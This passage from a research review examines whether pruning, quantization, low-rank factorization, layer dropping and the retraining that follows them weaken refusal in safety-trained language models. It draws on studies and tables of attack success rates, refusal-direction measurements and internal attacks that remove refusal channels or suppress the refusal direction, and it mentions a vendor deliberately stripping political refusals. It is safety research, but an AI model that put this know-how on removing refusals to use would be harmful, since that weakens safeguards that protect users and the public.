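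The new direction was almost identical to the old one in the quantized models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, but had often changed a lot in the pruned models. The table also gives attack success rates on 100 harmful prompts, scored by checking for refusal phrases.

| Version | Cosine with original direction | ASR, plain prompts | ASR, adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 1 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
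| Llama-2, Wanda with refusals as calibration text | 0.351 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.539 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2, pruned by weight size | 0.337 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3, original | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3, Wanda with refusals as calibration text | 0.732 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.902 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

Chhabra and Khalili's figures don't fit well with their conclusion that the change in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Two versions of Llama-2 had almost the same cosine, 0.351 and 0.337, but one complied with 17% of plain harmful prompts and the other with 60%. With Wanda, the version whose direction changed more was safer in both model families.

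Part of the change may come from selecting the most effective layer and token position separately for each model, since most of the comparisons therefore involve directions from different layers or positions. The one pruned model whose direction came from the same layer and position as before pruning had the highest cosine, 0.902.

The calibration results are more useful for predicting what factorization will do. Unstructured pruning reduced resistance to adversarial suffixes by 11 points less on Llama-2 and 9 points less on Llama-3 when the calibration text contained refusals than when it contained ordinary instructions. If the same holds for methods such as *SVD-LLM*, which also depend on calibration text, adding harmful requests and refusals to that text should protect some of the refusal signal. Nobody seems to have tested this on a low-rank model.

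Chhabra and Khalili also tried a repair that slightly strengthens the part of one layer's output that lies along the original refusal direction. It reduced attack success in most tests, by up to 41% in relative terms, and barely changed accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. The repair might work less well after truncation because it only amplifies the signal the matrix still produces. If truncation has removed every pattern that writes along the refusal direction, the repair will have no effect.

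A cosine also can't detect a signal that has weakened without changing direction, which truncation can cause. A better measure is how far harmful requests move the activations along the original direction. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) measured this in two models for a method that compresses the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Harmful prompts that the models normally refused produced strongly positive values at every layer. After compression, the values turned negative and followed those of prompts that the models do not refuse. The same measurement on a factorized model would show whether truncation had removed the signal.

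### The missing test of a compressed chat model

No published study seems to have compressed a safety-trained chat model with *ASVD*, *SVD-LLM* or a later SVD method and then tested it on harmful requests. *SVD-LLM* included a chat model, Vicuna-7B, but measured only its perplexity. Abbasi and colleagues used perplexity and multiple-choice reasoning tests, and *LACE-SVD* (2026) focused mainly on reasoning and language understanding. *SigmaScale* (2026) acknowledges that it did not examine longer writing. It also calls WikiText a poor choice of calibration data and uses it mainly for comparison with earlier methods. *ASVD* addresses misuse by requiring users to agree to terms that prohibit unethical applications.

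Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five SVD methods under identical conditions in *LowRankArena*, the field's standard test suite, and released more than 3 TiB of compressed models. The suite tests chat models on difficult exam questions, mathematics and instruction following, but it too includes no harmful requests.

Studies of compression and safety tend to leave out factorization. *UniComp* (2026) tests jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and false refusal in models compressed by pruning, quantization or distillation. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers the same three methods and measures ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness.

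Incoherent output would make the missing refusal test harder to interpret, especially on newer models. Shao and colleagues removed 20% of the parameters in the compressed matrices and measured perplexity on web text.

| Method | LLaMA-1-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| *ASVD* | 11.0 | 1,282 |
| *SVD-LLM* | 16.4 | 80.9 |
| MoDeGPT | 10.9 | 17.7 |

*ASVD* worked reasonably well on the older model but reduced the newer one to chance accuracy on multiple-choice tests. A low harmful compliance rate from such a model would be very weak evidence of refusal. *GA-SVD* (2026) also found that existing SVD methods damage the quality of generated text, and proposes a method designed to preserve it.

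The scoring method in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) would help. The paper's compressed models often produced incoherent text that looked like a refusal, so a judge model rated each response for both refusal and coherence. This separated genuine refusals from broken output and from coherent harmful answers.

The best models to test are mildly compressed ones that still write well. In *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026), the best method averaged 58.2 across six multiple-choice tests at a ratio of 0.9, compared with 58.5 for the original model and 50.3 for *SVD-LLM*. If a chat model compressed this mildly lost many of its refusals, general damage would be an unlikely explanation.

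Some evidence suggests that gentle factorization can damage one behavior while the usual checks look fine. In *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, Kennedy and Kennedy (2026) gave models two written procedures, asked for the exact steps of one, and counted the steps in the answer that did not belong to it. In Mistral-7B, an SVD truncation that raised perplexity by 7% added 1.7 wrong steps per answer, while pruning by weight size raised perplexity by 18% and added none. In Llama-3.1-8B, with perplexity up by 29% under both methods, SVD added 1.3 wrong steps and pruning added 0.07. A milder SVD truncation of the same model had no clear effect.

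Kennedy and Kennedy think SVD does more harm than pruning because its errors are concentrated in fewer directions. That would matter for refusal, since a concentrated error could remove one direction almost completely, while scattered errors would weaken many directions slightly. But the difference they measured is small, with the eight strongest directions holding 0.8% to 0.9% of the error under SVD and 0.5% to 0.6% under pruning. Their test also included no harmful requests, so SVD may not affect refusal in the same way.

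Multiverse Computing has released a compressed version of DeepSeek R1, described in *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), with more than 300 billion of the original 671 billion parameters removed. The company used tensor networks, which extend low-rank factorization by splitting a matrix into a chain or network of smaller pieces. It deliberately removed the model's refusals on political topics and states that the model's safety systems are unchanged. It reports results on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but none on harmful requests. Because it also retrained the model extensively after compression, a refusal test of the finished model could not show the effect of compression alone.

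## Whether the removal or the retraining after it causes the loss

Multiverse Computing retrained its model after compressing it. Most developers of heavily pruned models do the same, often with web text or ordinary instructions that contain few refusals. If the finished model refuses less than the original, the cause may be the removal, the retraining, or both.

### Retraining can weaken refusal in an intact model

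In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless instructions can weaken its refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later studies with the same result. In *HyperSafe* (2026), training small adapters (LoRA) on task data raised the average rate of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31% across the test sets. Instruction-following and common-sense data raised it the most.

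The experiments closest to retraining after pruning are in *SaLoRA* (2025), which reports that models gave more harmful responses after LoRA training on Alpaca, even though it describes the dataset as free of harmful content. Ma and colleagues also use LoRA and Alpaca to retrain models pruned with LLM-Pruner. If a chat model refused less after this pruning and retraining, the retraining alone might explain the loss.

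LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so freezing weights is not enough to protect refusal, as Wei and colleagues also found.

The choice of harmless examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on harmless examples weakened safety when they resembled harmful ones in the model's activations or gradients, so two sets of ordinary instructions could affect refusal quite differently. The plain web text that Gromov and colleagues use for recovery may have a different effect again, since it mostly contains no requests to answer.

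### Comparing four versions of one model

To separate the two causes, researchers need four versions of the same chat model. The letters stand for their refusal rates on harmful requests.

| | Not retrained | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | A | B |
| Parts removed | C | D |

Removal alone costs A − C, and retraining alone costs A − B. Someone who tests only the original and the finished product sees A − D. The difference between that total and the two separate losses is

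(A − D) − (A − C) − (A − B) = B + C − A − D.

The result is positive if removal and retraining together cause a larger loss than the sum of their separate losses, and negative if they cause a smaller one, perhaps because retraining repairs some of the damage.

Suppose the original model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the pruned, retrained model refuses 55%. If the intact model refuses 57% after the same retraining, then retraining is enough to explain nearly all of the loss. If it still refuses 93%, the removal must have played a part. Both models need to be retrained on the same data, for the same number of steps and with the same choice of weights to train. To check for general damage, the intact and pruned models also need to be tested, before and after retraining, on harmless prompts that call for short answers.

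Most published studies cover only part of this design. *Pruning for Protection* (2024) tested pruning without retraining, and two of its models, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, became more resistant to jailbreaks with no significant loss on benchmarks. So removal does not always weaken refusal. The table lists the versions each study tested besides the original model.

| Study | Intact, retrained | Pruned only | Pruned, retrained |
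|---|---|---|---|
| *SaLoRA* | Yes | No | No |
| *HyperSafe* | Yes | No | No |
| *Pruning for Protection* | No | Yes | No |
| Azizi and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Dhoka and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last study has all four versions but addresses a different question. Its researchers removed weights that help a model write harmful answers, then fine-tuned the intact and pruned models on harmful examples. After fine-tuning, the intact models' answers had a median harmfulness score of 9. The pruned models regained some of this ability, but more of their answers scored 4 or less, meaning they were coherent but practically useless. The experiment shows that the design is feasible, but it provides little evidence about ordinary compression.

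### Layer dropping with and without safety data

Dhoka and colleagues come closest to the full design for ordinary layer dropping. Their four small chat models originally refused 66% to 97% of unsafe *XSTest* prompts. After losing an eighth to a quarter of their layers, and before any retraining, they refused 29% to 51%, so removal alone caused a large loss. But removal also badly damaged the models in general, and none kept more than 7% of its mathematics score.

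The retraining data affected how many refusals came back. Dhoka and colleagues drew on six pools of examples, one of which combined harmful and harmless prompts with the original model's responses. The table compares three mixtures of a million tokens each for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Share of tokens from the safety pool | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
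| Original | – | 97% | 51% |
| Pruned, mixture chosen by a planning algorithm | 0% | 50% | 6% |
| Pruned, mixture weighted by damage | roughly 5% | about 68% | 9% |
| Pruned, equal mixture | 17% | about 99% | 59% |

(The approximate refusal rates follow from the reported combined scores. The 5% share is an estimate based on how much pruning damaged each ability.)

Without safety data, the retrained model refused half of the unsafe prompts. Pruning had already lowered its refusal rate to 51% or less, so this retraining lowered it by at most one more percentage point. With the equal mixture, refusal of unsafe prompts recovered completely, but the mathematics score recovered to only 21% of its original value. The model also went back to refusing harmless prompts, presumably because the target answers came from the original model, which refused half of them.

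The mixtures also differed in their other data, so the safety pool may not explain the whole difference. Still, these results suggest that a pruned model can relearn to refuse from fairly little data, even when other abilities recover slowly.

The comparison lacks an intact Qwen model retrained on the mixture without safety data. If that model also fell to about 50%, either pruning or retraining alone would be enough to explain the finished model's behavior. In that case, undoing the damage from pruning would not restore the refusals.

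*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a repair that writes the original model's refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tuned model. Applying this repair to a model that has been both pruned and retrained would show whether the remaining layers still respond to that direction.

### Refusal in the Minitron models

Large developers retrain pruned models for much longer. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways NVIDIA cut Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 billion parameters. To make Minitron-Depth, NVIDIA removed 16 consecutive layers out of 32, ending just before the last layer. To make Minitron-Width, it kept every layer and attention head but narrowed the residual stream and the MLPs. NVIDIA then trained both models on 94 billion tokens to match the unpruned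 model's next-token probabilities.

*UniComp* compares these models with the original Llama and with versions that had half of their individual weights removed and were not retrained. Its misuse test measures how often a model refuses malicious requests.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Misuse refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 61.4% | 76.8% |
| SparseGPT, no retraining | 80.1% | 48.3% | 36.9% |
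| Wanda, no retraining | 77.9% | 40.6% | 19.5% |
| Minitron-Depth | 36.0% | 60.9% | 30.0% |
| Minitron-Width | 35.6% | 58.0% | 51.6% |

Minitron-Depth lost 59% of its refusals and almost none of its MMLU score, but its GSM8K score fell by about as much as refusal. Whether refusal fell more than capability therefore depends on the capability test. *UniComp* concludes that distillation after such heavy pruning does not reliably recover the original model's behavior.

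But the pruned models probably never had this behavior. Sreenivas and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no chat or safety training, and released base versions of the pruned models. Shrestha and colleagues note that the public Minitron-Depth model predates NVIDIA's alignment training. The original model in *UniComp*, by contrast, is almost certainly the chat version. The paper says it uses instruction-tuned models unless otherwise noted, and its Llama scored 76.8% on GSM8K, compared with 48.6% for the base model in NVIDIA's tests.

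The two Minitron models also refused almost the same share of malicious requests, although NVIDIA removed very different parts from them. We would expect this if their refusal rates came from the base model and training data they share. Sreenivas and colleagues don't mention whether that data, which was collected for continued pretraining, contained any refusals.

NVIDIA also trained chat versions of the pruned models, using instruction examples and two rounds of preference training. The depth-pruned model's GSM8K score rose from 16.8% to 71.1%, though the prompting differed. Later training can therefore restore a skill that pruning seemed to have destroyed, and it may also restore refusal. The NVIDIA paper reports mathematics, coding and instruction-following tests for the chat versions, but no refusal tests. The fairest test would be to give the pruned and unpruned base models the same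 safety training and compare their refusals.

Low-Rank Clone, the other distilled model in *UniComp*, kept much more of its refusal behavior. This smaller version of Qwen-2.5-7B refused 81% of malicious requests, compared with 91% for the original. Its GSM8K score fell proportionally more, from 87% to 64%. Combining compression with distillation therefore does not have to remove refusal, although the paper does not establish why this model kept more of it.

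*UniComp*'s overall safety score hides most of these differences. Minitron-Depth scores 86 out of 100 despite a large loss on misuse, because the paper averages that loss with slight gains on jailbreaks and *XSTest*. The jailbreak figures are also doubtful. Several match misuse figures for other models to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error, and the automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 8 of 13 jailbreak responses, compared with all 13 on misuse. The paper's finding that safety is unrelated to retained performance (rank correlation −0.04) relies on this combined score, so it is weak evidence that compression affects refusal and capability separately.

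A broader survey also points to training as the more important factor. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 small chat models in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* and found that 37% complied with more than half of direct harmful requests. Vulnerability was closely related to training data and methods, not to model size. This correlation across different models is a reason not to blame compression whenever a small model refuses too few harmful requests, though it doesn't prove that training is the cause.

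### Rebuilding refusal in other weights

Retraining can also make refusal harder to remove. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) identify the MLP channels that respond most differently to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They switch off the most important of these and train the model to prefer safe responses. As training continues, they switch off more until all the identified channels are inactive, which forces the model to learn to refuse with other weights. They then switch every channel back on, so the finished model is no smaller than the original.

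The training uses direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example has a prompt, a preferred response y⁺, such as a refusal, and a rejected response y⁻, such as a harmful answer. If p is the probability the model gives a response and p₀ is the probability from a frozen reference model, training minimizes

−log σ( β [ log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)) ] ),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. This raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used 1,000 safety examples, 850 from Alpaca and 150 harmless *XSTest* prompts.

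They then attacked the original and finished models. The first three attacks change the model's internals, and a judge scores the responses from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1. The last column shows the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled, averaged over ten ways of rewording them.

| Model | Channels removed (TwinBreak) | Channels removed (NeuroStrike) | Refusal direction suppressed | Reworded prompts |
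|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

The paper reports reductions of up to about 90% for some attacks, though the largest in the table is 96%. Llama-3.2-3B improved least. The attacks that remove channels select them again from the trained model, so the training protected against more than the loss of the original channels. Removing three times as many channels with TwinBreak raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

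The models lost little capability on the benchmarks tested. MMLU scores changed by between −3.2 and +0.7 points, and the largest loss on any test was 3.7 points, for Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 14 points. These benchmarks usually have multiple-choice answers, so the effect on writing is unknown. False refusals stayed at 4% or below, but the test prompts came from the same *XSTest* collection as some of the training prompts.

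Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also separated the effect of switching off channels from that of the extra training, a control that most compression studies lack. On Gemma-2-2B, the same preference training with every channel active lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52. Switching off random channels during training lowered it to 0.50, switching off all the safety-related channels at once lowered it to 0.38, and the gradual method lowered it to 0.23. Preference training alone accounts for about 40% of the improvement, and the rest depends on which channels were off and when.

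Refusal's dependence on a few components is therefore partly a result of training, and developers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues reached a similar result with attention heads, and Ying and colleagues with channels. Findings about Llama-2-chat may therefore not apply to a model trained differently. Even if an ordinary redundancy score selected some of the channels behind refusal, a model trained to spread refusal across more components might have enough others left to keep refusing.

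Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not test ordinary compression, and they give no capability scores for the finished models after the attacks. The judge gives useless text a low score, so some of the apparent resistance could come from models that no longer write well. A direct test would use the same ordinary method to compress the original model, the model with preference training alone and the finished model, then compare their refusals and short harmless answers before any recovery training.
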